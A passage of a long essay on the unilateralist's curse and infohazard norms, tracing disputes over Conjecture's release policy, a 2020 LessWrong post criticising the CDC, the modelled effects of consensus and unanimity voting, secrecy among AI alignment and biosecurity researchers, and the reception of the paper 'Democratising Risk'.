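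Conjecture chose the strictest version of the norm for that decision, allowing a single member to keep a project closed. One reader of the policy noticed that the rule became harder to satisfy as more people learned a secret. In the model, all three members of a small project consent to a beneficial release with V = +1 60% of the time, but all ten members of a larger project do so only 18% of the time. Requiring outsiders to agree as well makes release rarer still, but it could be worthwhile because colleagues tend to share mistakes that an outsider might catch.

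Conjecture's employees at least accepted the rules as a condition of their work, before they learned any secrets, whereas the students at Brown had made no such agreement with anyone. Anthropic, another AI company, has described a looser procedure, in which it weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI.

Another commenter on the policy objected to "decision-by-consensus" in any organisation that has to move fast, and preferred to let one person decide and some number of colleagues overrule the decision. The commenter wanted outside advisers to promise an answer within a month or so, because otherwise a step that ought to take days would take months. The commenter also worried that Leahy would be the only person to know everything and would have nobody to discuss it with, and recommended that a second person know all the secrets too.

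Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter and to write better guidelines after trying it for some months. One reader asked for a report after six months on how the policy was working, and added that the company might have trouble writing one without giving something away.

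## How a consensus rule becomes a veto, 2020

Two years before Conjecture let any member of a project keep it closed, LessWrong's users argued over whether worried readers should have a similar power over a blog post. In early March 2020, as the coronavirus spread in the United States, two contributors, Elizabeth and Jim, published *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*. Many Americans relied on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US agency that handles epidemics, for advice. Elizabeth and Jim argued that much of it was misleading.

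As late as 29 February, the CDC reported that the virus was not spreading within American communities. But for most of February it had tested few people who had not been to China or near a confirmed case, so it had little chance of detecting community spread. The CDC also did not recommend masks for healthy people. Elizabeth and Jim guessed that it wanted to save masks for hospitals. They accepted that this might be the best use of them, but objected that the agency was putting the result it wanted ahead of the truth. They told readers to keep washing their hands, but not to treat the CDC's word as final when it called something safe or unnecessary.

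None of this was secret. The holders, in this case, were all the people who could compare the CDC's web pages with published research.

### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, who argued with Kosoy about publication rules later that year, objected at length in the comments. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the post would do harm, and that this alone obliged the authors to discuss it with other people first. As he understood it, they had noticed the risk, judged it small and published without asking anyone. He called this "the very definition of Unilateralist's curse" and said that if LessWrong could not get this right, he was terrified of how it would handle AI.

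Manheim feared that the post would spread beyond LessWrong and lead uninformed people to ignore the only institution able to respond to the epidemic. Another reader worried about vaccines, since many people who had said they would get vaccinated in the 2009 flu pandemic later refused. Manheim also thought several of the criticisms were wrong or relied on hindsight. For instance, the authors had blamed the CDC for restrictions on private testing that other parts of the government had imposed.

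One of the authors replied that evidence against particular claims would change their mind, and that they would withdraw the post if enough claims proved false. They were less sure that bad consequences would be reason enough. Perhaps people were better off trusting the CDC because that trust led them to get vaccinated, they argued, but nobody could check this if evidence against the CDC's advice might be suppressed.

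Someone else asked Manheim how many people he had consulted before posting his own criticism, which might lead readers to trust the CDC too much. He had discussed the general problem with experts but had not asked anyone to vet the comment. He had since asked three people in the field about the post, and they agreed with him but did not want to be involved. The post's authors could not question them or find out how much they knew. Another reader who wanted the post taken down had written a long critique but withheld it because it was too uncivil.

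Ben Pace, who had organised the Petrov Day exercise and helped run the site, understood Manheim to want the post removed until biosecurity specialists had vetted it and the authors had added their advice, and he refused. In *Thoughts on LessWrong's infohazard policies*, he wrote that he would take down a plausible design for a pathogen that could kill millions, but that criticism of a government agency was very different. He argued that such criticism helped people decide how to protect themselves, and that institutions were most likely to change during a crisis. He also denied that the authors had acted as unilateralists, because this was not a case where 95% of people thought the post harmful and 5% thought it good.

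Manheim answered that he had never claimed the post threatened human survival. He wanted higher standards on LessWrong, and he thought telling uninformed people to stop listening to the CDC was much worse than discussing its failures. In a separate exchange, he conceded that he should have focused on the post's mistakes instead of calling it an infohazard.

Elizabeth later reviewed the post's eight main claims. Five described past events, and nothing learned since had changed the authors' interpretation of them. On the other three, she judged that the CDC had been right about packages and wrong about masks, and that its statement about people leaving quarantine was too ambiguous to settle. In June 2020 Manheim published *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem*, admitting that he had been slow to recognise the threat and sometimes wrong. He also thought he had followed experts too closely,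 when the infectious disease specialists he read had been even slower than he was.

The authors would probably have gained from consulting Manheim, who could have corrected the claim about private testing before publication. Requiring the specialists' approval, however, would have given the decision to people who, by his own account, were behind. The post's accuracy does not show that it was harmless, since nobody measured its effect on trust in the CDC.

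### The same problem in reverse

Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong contributor, replied to Manheim that the curse also applies to vetoes, because whoever vetoes something has probably overestimated how bad it is. Davis also doubted that bolder publishing about institutions was harmful, since it would produce more good criticism as well as more bad, which seemed to him a fair trade. Manheim thought this was the wrong comparison, because the post attacked an agency at the start of an epidemic, and he urged Davis to read the 2016 paper.

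Davis had sometimes seen people use the curse to justify censorship when they seemed to be protecting a group's power, so Davis reread the paper to see what it supported and wrote a separate post. The paper supports Davis's point about vetoes, since Bostrom and colleagues treat blocking as the original problem "with merely the sign reversed". They illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

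Davis applied this to a forum. An author who publishes a post that most members think is harmful acts unilaterally, but so does a reviewer who censors a post that the other reviewers think is fine. If any one of five reviewers can block a post with V = +1, at least one of them will do so as often as at least one of five authors would publish a post with V = −1.

One commenter replied that this was already prominent in the paper, and that reviewers could avoid the problem by taking a vote with the author. Another pointed out that vetoes differ in how much they prevent. When a member of the Security Council vetoes a resolution, other countries can often act without it. If LessWrong had removed the post about the CDC, the authors could have put it on another website, but a norm they felt bound to follow everywhere would have stopped them from publishing it at all.

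A veto also does less damage if each author needs the consent of only one colleague. Suppose five people could each publish something, each asks a different colleague, and all ten make independent errors. A harmful release with V = −1 then happens 12.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% if the five act alone, while a beneficial one with V = +1 still happens 99.8% of the time. One pessimistic colleague can stop only one of the five. But the rule gives much less protection against harmful releases if authors can keep asking colleagues until one agrees.

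### How much worse a wrong release must be

The choice between voting rules depends on how many beneficial releases a group will give up to prevent a harmful one. For five holders with the same errors as before, requiring four approvals blocks more releases, both beneficial and harmful, than a majority vote does, but fewer than unanimity does.

| Approvals needed | Harmful release happens (V = −1) | Beneficial release happens (V = +1) |
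|---|---|---|
| Any one | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Out of a hundred harmful proposals and a hundred beneficial ones, requiring unanimity instead of a majority prevents about three more harmful releases but also blocks about 55 more beneficial ones. If these are the only two options, and harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common, unanimity is better only when releasing a harmful proposal is at least 17.7 times as bad as withholding a beneficial one.

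Requiring four approvals out of five is often better than requiring only one or all five. Each holder judges correctly 84.1% of the time, so each approval multiplies the odds that a release is beneficial by 0.841/0.159, or 5.3. If four people approve and one objects, the objection cancels one approval. Starting from even odds, the remaining three approvals raise the odds to 5.3³, or about 149 to 1. Letting the objector block the release makes sense only if a wrong release would do more than 149 times as much harm as wrongly withholding the information.

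The next table gives the average loss per decision, counting one wrong silence as a loss of 1.

| Cost of a wrong release | Majority | Four of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 3.12 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

A group can also keep majority voting and ask each member to be more cautious. If each of the five members approves only when their estimate is above 0.5, a majority approves the harmful release 0.3% of the time and the beneficial one 82.5% of the time. This is slightly better than requiring four approvals without the extra caution.

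The case for unanimity is stronger when people judge badly. If each of the five is right 70% of the time, unanimity becomes the best of these rules once a wrong release does 12.7 times as much harm as wrongly withholding. If each is right 60% of the time, the threshold is 3.4. The threshold also falls if most proposals are harmful. But it rises quickly with group size, because a single objection must then outweigh more approvals. For ten people who are each right 70% of the time, it is nearly 880.

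Wrongly releasing a pathogen design could plausibly do hundreds of times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, since release could kill millions while withholding might only delay a defence. But with the post about the CDC, lives were at stake either way. Publishing it might lead readers to distrust the agency and ignore a later quarantine, while withholding it might leave them too trusting to prepare. Manheim gave reasons to worry about lost trust, but no reason to think it many times more dangerous than too much trust.

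These odds are calculated as if every vote were equally informative, but sometimes one objector knows much more than the others. In the model, if four estimates are +0.5 and the fifth is −3, the pooled evidence is against release, although the vote is four to one in favour. The objector can correct this by telling the others how serious the danger looks, and why. The four approvals are also weaker evidence if they all rest on the same mistake. In either case, a vote is much more useful after a discussion.

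### What a unanimity rule does to voters

All these figures assume that people vote on their own estimate, whatever the voting rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that rational jurors would not always do so. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others have voted guilty. Their votes suggest that they saw evidence of guilt, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence may have good reason to vote guilty too. If everyone reasons like this, juries can convict more innocent people under unanimity than under majority rule, and making the jury larger does not remove the error.

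The same reasoning applies to a group that must agree before releasing something. Suppose each of five holders sees either a green light for "release" or a red light for "keep secret". Each light is right 70% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A holder who sees green always consents, and one who sees red consents with probability s. Each holder therefore consents to a harmful release with probability 0.3 + 0.7s and to a beneficial one with probability 0.7 + 0.3s.

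One red light makes the odds 7 to 3 that the release is harmful. In equilibrium, consent from the other four must exactly balance this, which requires

((0.7 + 0.3s)/(0.3 + 0.7s))^4 = 7/3,

and so s = 0.58. Someone who sees a red light should consent more often than not.

| Rule for five holders | Harmful release happens | Beneficial release never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 16.3% | 16.3% |
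| Unanimity, and each follows their own light | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| Unanimity, and each allows for the others' votes | 17.8% | 48.8% |

The unanimity rule prevents nearly all harmful releases and most beneficial ones if each holder votes on their own assessment, but if holders vote strategically, it allows more harmful releases and blocks more beneficial ones than a majority vote does. The gap is wider with eleven holders. A majority vote makes each kind of mistake 7.8% of the time, while strategic voters under unanimity approve the harmful release 20.5% of the time and block the beneficial one 47.8% of the time.

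Holders do better when their information comes in degrees, because those with mild doubts can consent while those with serious worries still object. In the model with V = −1 or +1, five holders who use their vetoes as sparingly as they should allow a harmful release 5% of the time and block a beneficial one 8% of the time, though a majority vote still does better. The strategic problem disappears when a wrong release is bad enough. In the example with lights, a holder who sees red should always object once a wrong release is 12.7 times as bad as a wrong silence, and unanimity becomes the best rule at the same point.

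Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory on students in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. The experimenters chose a red or a blue jar at random, and each student privately saw a ball that matched the jar's colour 70% of the time. The students then voted on the jar's colour in groups of three or six. Some groups decided by majority, while others could answer "red" only if everyone voted red. Students earned more when their group was right.

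Under the unanimity rule, many students voted red after seeing a blue ball. In groups of three they did so a little over a third of the time, compared with a predicted 31%, and in groups of six nearly half the time, compared with a predicted 65%. The larger groups therefore adjusted for the rule less than predicted. Wrong "red" answers should in theory have risen from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six, but they became rarer. The tradeoff was that the larger groups more often failed to answer "red" when it was correct.

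Reviewers would probably behave somewhat like these students, in that some would drop mild objections, but too few to keep the group from blocking too much. The students had equal reason to avoid blocking too much and blocking too little, but a reviewer who expects blame for a disaster, and none for a useful post that never appeared, has less reason to give way. In some rounds the students held a straw poll before the real vote. Most reported honestly what they had seen, and the final votes largely followed the poll. Reviewers who hold such a poll can see how isolated an objection is before anyone uses a veto.

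### Letting readers vote

Davis suggested that LessWrong might already have a good enough safeguard in karma, the score a post receives from readers' votes. If one user wrongly decides to publish somebody's home address, the many readers who know better will vote the post down. This works only if a low score makes the post obscure enough to prevent the harm. A popular post could still be dangerous, but Davis thought the curse would not be the cause, since most of the community would have made the same mistake as the author.

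The problem with karma is that readers vote after publication. One commenter pointed out that a stranger can copy an address before the post disappears, although most bad posts do little harm and people learn from other posts' scores. For an airborne HIV variant, one download could be enough. Karma is therefore a reasonable check on gradual or repairable harms, but it cannot replace review before an irreversible release.

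Readers may also know less than the people who could publish, but this matters less if their errors are independent. Suppose 101 readers judge a post with V = −1, and their typical error is three times as large as a holder's. Each reader is right 63% of the time, but a majority of them wrongly approves the post about 0.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a majority of five well-informed holders. If the readers also share a misconception that makes every post look better by 1.5, a majority approves this one about 91% of the time, and adding more readers makes the mistake more likely.

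Such misconceptions are likely when only a specialist would recognise the danger. The specialist can explain the danger in a comment, but the explanation may spread the hazard and, as the same commenter noted, looks very much like an attempt to impose a veto. A specialist who votes against the post without explaining has one vote among many. LessWrong could give some readers' votes more weight, but it would first have to decide whose judgment to trust.

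Voting suited the post about the CDC better than it would suit a secret. Readers could check the claims against public sources, and the authors corrected the passage on private testing after Manheim complained. But Manheim was most worried about people who weren't voting. LessWrong posts occasionally attract a large outside audience, and one had drawn more than 15,000 clicks. Regular readers might vote for a post because they can allow for its exaggerations, and a high score then helps it reach outside readers who can't.

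Several participants therefore suggested restricting the audience instead of the author. One thought such criticism should be written in dense academic language, which would keep it available to researchers but make it less influential on public opinion. Another proposed adding a disclaimer if a post began to spread. Someone also suggested showing some posts only to logged-in users. Manheim said this would have reduced his concern by 95%, but LessWrong had not yet built the feature.

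## The charge of conformity and suppressed dissent, 2020 to 2025

The argument over the CDC post was about one article, but other critics worried about how a habit of holding back affects a community over many years. Some wrote about the unilateralist's curse itself. Others objected to secrecy about information hazards in general, or to the way effective altruists treated people who criticised the movement.

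### Whether people already conform enough

*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) raises the possibility that people already follow the principle of conformity without knowing it. An instinct to go along with others may be a fault in someone deciding alone, but in a unilateralist situation it might produce about the right amount of caution. A person who then adopted the principle deliberately would correct for the curse twice. Freitas-Groff thought the right degree of conformity was hard to know, and contrasted the 2016 paper's advice with the work of Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who blames conformity for terrible group decisions.

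Correcting for the curse twice could do considerable harm. Suppose habitual reluctance already leads four holders to use a threshold of 1, which is about right for four people in the 2016 model. After reading the paper, each raises it to 2.

| Threshold of each of four holders | Harmful release happens (V = −1) | Beneficial release never happens (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% |
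| 2 | 0.5% | 50.1% |

The LessWrong contributor who in 2020 called the curse mostly good did not doubt that such reluctance exists. People reflexively agree with a group, stay loyal to their friends, and fear punishments that range from execution to a lost promotion. Better ways of doing things are also hard to find. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle, so the contributor wanted anyone trying to stop an action to identify the specific harm it would do. The contributor made an exception for weapons technology, but thought that people already understood its dangers and that well-meaning individuals played only a minor part in it. The horsepox paper counts against this view, since experts disagreed about how dangerous the paper was and nobody involved wanted to bring back smallpox.

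Laboratory evidence on conformity is mixed. *The power of social influence* (2023), a replication of Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, describes how Asch asked people to judge the length of a line after they heard six of his confederates give wrong answers aloud. On average, 35% of the participants went along with the group's obviously wrong answer.

Experiments on advice have found the opposite fault, that people give others' judgments too little weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combines 129 sets of data, found that people move their estimates only 39% of the way towards an adviser's. If the adviser is as good a judge as they are, they should move halfway. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), participants favoured their own judgment even when told how they compared with the adviser, and on average they missed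 13% of the possible gain in accuracy. If two people's errors are independent and equally large, moving 39% of the way cuts the variance of the error by 47.6%, only slightly less than the 50% from moving halfway.

Both findings can be true of the same person. Asch's participants answered in front of a group, whereas people in advice experiments usually revise an estimate with nobody watching. People may listen too little to others when they form an opinion and then give way too much when they state it. In that case they would need more of the private adjustment that the 2016 paper recommends, and less public deference. In the experiments by Lewis, Allen and colleagues, people mostly acted too readily, which also suggests that their instincts do not already offset the curse. But nobody in these debates had measured how much biosecurity or AI researchers discount others' views in private or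 defer to them in public.

The best reply to the charge of excess conformity is that unilateral action has done more good than harm so far, but that this could change suddenly, as a commenter on the 2020 post argued. If the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later. But some future inventions could decide whether humanity survives, so one person's mistake might do much more than bring an invention forward slightly.

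Another commenter answered that people in every age could have said this about their own inventions, from bronze to gunpowder, and that things had not turned out very badly for humanity in general. That record offers little reassurance, because people could look back on it only if humanity had survived. Armstrong had made the related point in 2016 that theory matters more as past experience becomes less useful.

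Irreversible harm justifies blocking more beneficial releases to prevent harmful ones. In the table, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 prevents about 8 in 100 harmful releases but blocks about 44 in 100 beneficial ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the higher threshold is worthwhile when a harmful release does more than 5.3 times as much damage as the loss of a beneficial one. Publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal virus could easily exceed that ratio, but most disclosures probably would not, so the objection still applies to them.

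### One guru and ninety followers

Deferring to a majority makes sense only if its members have partly thought for themselves. Another commenter on the 2020 post imagined a population in which 90% of people belong to one religion and take their opinion on some topic from its guru. The other 10% follow many different gods and gurus, but all of them think this guru is wrong. Anyone who only counts how many people hold each view will treat the guru's plans as multilateral and the minority as unilateralists.

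Suppose that ten people in a group of a hundred dissent and the rest follow a guru, and that the guru and each dissenter are independently right 70% of the time. The followers add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. Each dissenter multiplies the odds against the guru by 7/3, and the guru's opinion cancels one of the ten. The evidence therefore favours the minority by (7/3)^9, or about 2,050 to 1. Even if the guru were right 99% of the time, the odds would be about 48 to 1 in the minority's favour.

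Real communities are less extreme, but correlated errors have a similar effect. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the average of the whole group's estimates is never more accurate than the average of two independent estimates, however many people take part.

Another participant in the discussion thought that the curse mattered especially among effective altruists, because similar ideas of the common good had drawn most of them to the movement. That similarity makes the model's assumption of shared aims more realistic, but it also makes shared mistakes more likely.

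A defender of deference can reply that shared sources weaken approval as evidence, as well as disapproval. If everyone in a laboratory learned from the same professor that publishing is harmless, their agreement is poor evidence that it is safe. The sensible response is to count independent sources instead of people, and to consult someone from outside the group. A lone dissenter without independent evidence still has little reason to overrule everybody else.

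The commenter who invented the guru also mentioned a technique from Philip Tetlock's forecasting research. When forecasters who seldom agree reach the same conclusion, it deserves even more confidence than they express individually. A group can use this technique only if some members seriously consider that the rest might be wrong. Someone worried about unilateral action will be tempted to discourage those members.

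### When the disputed act is speech

The same commenter proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," meaning that all members should form their own view of the world and the group should combine these views before it does anything important. This is close to the 2016 slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", but independent thinking helps a group only if people tell one another what they think.

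For many actions, dissenters can comply with the group's decision and still argue against it. A nation can argue for cooling the planet without cooling it, and Connor Leahy defended releasing his model while he kept it to himself. But when the disputed act is publishing an argument, a person who complies has to withhold the argument too, so the group will know no more if it votes again a year later.

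A textbook model of herding gives an idea of how much this can cost. Suppose people state their opinions one after another. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and goes along with the earlier speakers whenever the evidence from their statements outweighs that one clue. Once two more people have spoken for one answer than for the other, everyone afterwards repeats it, whatever their own clue suggests. The group settles on the wrong answer with probability

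1/(1 + (7/3)²) = 15.5%,

and adding more people does not help. If 101 people each reported their own clue instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand cases.

Some popular advice would make this worse. The EA Wiki suggests a norm of deferring to "the beliefs or actions" of other members. Bostrom and colleagues asked people to defer only in their actions. People who also deferred in their beliefs would soon have no dissenting views to report.

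One way to defend the principle that people should argue against bad ideas and not suppress them is to treat arguments differently from instructions. The distinction came up in the comments on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), a forum post about the reception of a paper critical of effective altruists' approach to existential risk. After one participant stated the principle, another asked whether it covered recipes for untraceable poisons, or the most promising ways to make a bioweapon that would kill everyone. A third replied that these were more like instructions, whereas the dispute was about suppressing arguments because people might believe them.

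A single reader can misuse instructions, but an argument usually has to persuade many people before it changes anything, and critics can answer it in the meantime. So a group could require agreement before anyone publishes a method and still let people argue about whether to publish it.

In intermediate cases, someone who thinks a reported weapon would not work may be unable to explain why without describing how to build it. The group can then hear the objection in private before it votes, but only if it has already told the dissenter enough to object. Ordinary criticism of an institution or a research programme seldom raises this difficulty, and a duty to keep silent in those cases prevents the group from finding out that the majority is mistaken.

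### Infohazard claims that nobody can check

In 2023 Beren Millidge, an AI alignment researcher, argued against the field's secrecy. Millidge had once favoured strong infohazard norms but turned against them after seeing how they worked in practice. The argument is about infohazard norms in general, not the unilateralist's curse.

Millidge thought that the norms rewarded exaggeration. People who call their idea an infohazard gain status by implying that it is powerful and that they are responsible enough to hide it. Nobody can refute the idea without hearing it, so they lose nothing if they are wrong and never learn from the mistake. Millidge had often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, and later found that it had been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed results. These people had rarely searched properly, since a long search seems wasted on an idea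 they do not plan to pursue. Even an idea missing from the literature may have been tried and failed, because researchers usually cannot publish failures.

Suppose, for illustration, that one new idea in fifty would be dangerous to publish, and that people judge an idea correctly 84.1% of the time. If an idea looks dangerous to its owner, the chance that it is dangerous is only 9.7%, so owners who withhold ideas without consulting anyone will mostly be hiding harmless ones. The chance rises to 36% if one colleague independently agrees, and to 75% if two do.

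Millidge wanted people to call an idea infohazardous only when they had strong empirical evidence for it and could meet four conditions:

1. The idea substantially advances AI capabilities, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real AI systems at scale.
3. Machine-learning researchers do not already know about it.
4. It has no implications for safety, so that it would only advance capabilities.

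These conditions would end most secrecy among alignment researchers. Showing that an idea works at scale means building it, and Millidge acknowledged that people in the field often look down on anyone who does such work. An idea that helped safety slightly and capabilities enormously would also fail to qualify for secrecy, though it might be exactly the kind of idea to withhold. The testing requirement would be worse in biology, since nobody should build a pandemic virus to show that its design is dangerous. Millidge did not propose it for biology, and agreed that someone who discovered how to train AI a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet.

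Secrecy can also give more power to people who are already powerful. Senior staff tend to see the most secret material and to decide what counts as dangerous, so access becomes a mark of rank. A leader can defend a decision by saying that the reasons for it are too dangerous to share. Millidge warned that someone acting in bad faith could use the same excuse to stop colleagues from telling each other what they know about misconduct, or to threaten a whistleblower with dismissal, but named no organisation where this had happened.

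A common proposal is to let a small group of trusted people see everything, much as Conjecture planned to consult trusted outsiders. Millidge expected such a group to be overloaded, and thought most of the discoveries the field needed would come from people outside the group. Einstein made his early discoveries while working in a patent office, and could hardly have made them if the professors at a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves.

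An alignment researcher replying to a different critic gave one of the best arguments for holding back. Some ideas would be important if they worked, and anyone building advanced AI would then have to discover them anyway. The first person to discover such an idea can keep quiet until someone else publishes it, then discuss it freely. Others may learn of a working idea somewhat later, but little is lost if the idea is worthless, so it matters less that people exaggerate how important their ideas are.

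The argument is weaker when safety researchers need the idea in the meantime. The same researcher agreed that alignment work goes better and faster when people share it, and so preferred to weigh each case separately. But the researcher also found these decisions stressful and never expected to learn whether the decisions were right, so judging case by case does not solve Millidge's problem of missing feedback.

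### Deference in biosecurity

Nadia Montazeri, also concerned with infohazards in general, described similar problems that year among effective altruists who work on biosecurity. Even senior people disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss, and they could not easily explain a decision to a newcomer without spreading the information further. Newcomers therefore deferred to them without learning their reasons. She said that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) effectively controlled all of the movement's efforts to bring people into the field, and that its staff were unusually cautious and had too little time to explain their thinking.

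A biosecurity researcher who read a draft of Montazeri's post complained about a "gospel" of approved projects. Junior people kept asking whether the researcher would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as though there were nothing else to do. If they all learned the same short list from the same few people, their agreement is no better evidence than the agreement of the guru's followers.

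Montazeri used one item on the list, a stockpile of high-end respirators, to illustrate how secrecy hinders policy. At $500 each, respirators for 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion. They last around five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year, excluding storage. Before paying, a government would want to know which pathogens justify the expense and why ordinary equipment would not be enough. The advocates may consider those details too dangerous to reveal. A professor sympathetic to the movement reportedly could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

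The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, another funder, replied that infohazards were only one cause of the field's opacity. Funders also kept quiet because writing things up took time, and because openness might affect their public image or their relations with donors. The grantmaker thought these other obstacles were easier to remove, and recommended more open discussion of safer subjects, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons.

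If this is right, abolishing infohazard norms would leave much of the silence in place. The reply also supports part of Montazeri's complaint, since an outsider cannot tell whether a silent funder is protecting the public or its own relationships. Montazeri suggested, among other things, a clearer manual, a secure forum and a hotline that newcomers could text for advice. The hotline would make it easier to consult someone without giving that person a veto.

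### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised the field that studies threats to humanity's survival and long-term future, arguing that its methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They called for better tools for assessing risk, more attention to people with different values, and more caution about extreme measures justified as preventing a catastrophe. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines hopes for a technologically transformed humanity with the view that the far future matters enormously.

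In her forum post, Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that she and Luke Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the authors had chosen about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. The published text was version 28. Many effective altruists criticised it courteously and improved it. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend the field's funders. Cremer did not know whether that fear was justified. Several readers thanked the authors privately and asked not to be named.

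Funders replied in the same discussion. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to fund or encourage further criticism. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for that organisation, and saw no risk in the paper that should have made the authors consider withholding it. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants, also wanted to support critiques.

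These promises are good evidence of how those funders wanted to behave, but the earlier fear may still have done harm, because researchers who expect to lose money may keep quiet even if no one would have punished them. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) presents a model in which the same desire for approval can sustain either a culture of questioning or a trap in which people conform. People in the trap need not be hostile to dissent. They withdraw cooperation from someone because it seems best given what they believe at the time, and others anticipate this and adjust their behavior. The model explains how such a trap could persist, but it is not evidence that effective altruism was in one.

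A commenter called Rubi offered a simpler explanation for the hostile reviews, that the authors had argued their case poorly. Rubi said they covered too many subjects and neglected the case for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list open questions, somewhat like a research agenda, and that no one expected the field's orthodox papers to answer every possible objection. Another participant doubted that funders could reliably judge a paper's quality separately from their opinion of its conclusions.

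An exchange in the comments illustrates that difficulty. Michael Plant, who studies happiness, had urged the charity evaluator GiveWell about once a year since 2015 to take measures of wellbeing more seriously, and felt that its staff regarded him as a crank. An Open Philanthropy researcher replied that he had investigated the subject himself in 2015 and found the evidence weak. Open Philanthropy had released some notes of his conversations but no report on his conclusions, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the idea had been considered and rejected or simply ignored.

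Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement whom the forum had banned, claimed to have co-written an earlier version of *Democratising Risk*. One commenter called the failure to disclose this extremely deceptive. Cremer answered that Torres and Kemp had begun a very early draft, which she later joined, and that the three had stopped working together because they disagreed about its tone and content. She wrote that the reviewers she had described saw a completely different paper and had not raised Torres as a concern. She added that effective altruists had been kind to her since publication. None of this disproves the reported pressure, but readers have only Cremer and Kemp's word for what the reviewers said in private.

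Neither Cremer's post nor the replies from MacAskill, the other funders and Rubi mention the unilateralist's curse. Cremer did ask the movement to "stop classifying everything as info hazards", but the reviewers she described were worried about money. Rubi came closer to the argument for restricting disclosure, writing that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of a wrong argument if people would do harm by believing it. But Rubi left the decision to funders, and did not ask people with information to learn from the reluctance of others who had it too.

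### Prizes for criticism, and who has to seek consensus

Later critics repeated Cremer's account and added their own. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), whose authors used a pseudonym, describes fierce conflict over *Democratising Risk* in 2021 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and says that superiors elsewhere had quietly censored people who criticised prominent figures. Another set of complaints from early 2023 described critics who feigned ignorance so that they could phrase objections as questions. Several of these texts mention the same conflict over *Democratising Risk*, so it should be counted only once.

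In 2025 Bob Jacobs, a former member of the movement, used the same case to argue that effective altruists welcome criticism only when it doesn't challenge their finances or ideology. Jacobs blamed this on the movement's reliance on large donors and on a forum voting system that gives popular users more power, including the power to bury dissent. Jacobs wrote the essay as part of a project to summarise existing critiques, and attributed conformity to money and status rather than to the curse.

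Jacobs discussed an apparent counterexample, a 2022 contest that awarded $120,000 to 31 of 341 critical essays. A reader commenting on *How democratic is effective altruism really* (2025), the forum post that introduced Jacobs's essay, counted only four winners that criticised effective altruism itself. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022) had complained beforehand that the contest took the movement's core assumptions for granted, and the judges gave that essay an honourable mention.

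The count of four does not show that the judges were biased. They gave prizes to one in eleven of the 341 entries, so if 44 entries had criticised the movement itself, four of those would be expected to win. Nobody in the discussion reported how many such entries there were. The contest's rules could also have discouraged them, in which case the bias would have come before the judging.

Other readers objected that Jacobs had repeated old arguments and ignored the possibility that *Democratising Risk* was a weak paper, even though Rubi's comment saying so had received 161 upvotes. One reader replied that the earlier debate about democratic reform had been inconclusive, so people could reasonably raise it again. *Criticism is sanctified in EA* makes the opposite complaint from Jacobs's, that effective altruists give criticism too much respect. It argues that a discouraging critic may drive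 someone away from a valuable project, and may be doing so to protect their own territory.

This evidence consists of testimony and a few counts of prizes and votes. None of it measures how many people withheld a criticism, what they feared, or whether they would have behaved differently in another field. Asch's experiments and those on advice were systematic, but they did not study these communities. An anonymous survey could ask researchers about criticisms they decided not to publish. Telling whether effective altruists are unusual would also require a comparison with other academic fields, since people may avoid offending their funders anywhere.

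The forecaster Nuño Sempere did complain about the curse by name. He felt that effective altruism's leaders used it to restrain ordinary members, who had to "build consensus" before trying anything risky, while Open Philanthropy could give $30 million to OpenAI and call it good judgment. This is one person's impression, and it concerns projects and grants more than disclosure. If it is accurate, the leaders were misapplying the argument, because a large funder is in a unilateralist situation more often than most people are.

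## Group review, disclosure deadlines and the right to speak out, 2024 to 2026

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror life. Natural DNA twists to the right, and natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks. In a mirror bacterium, all such molecules would be reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

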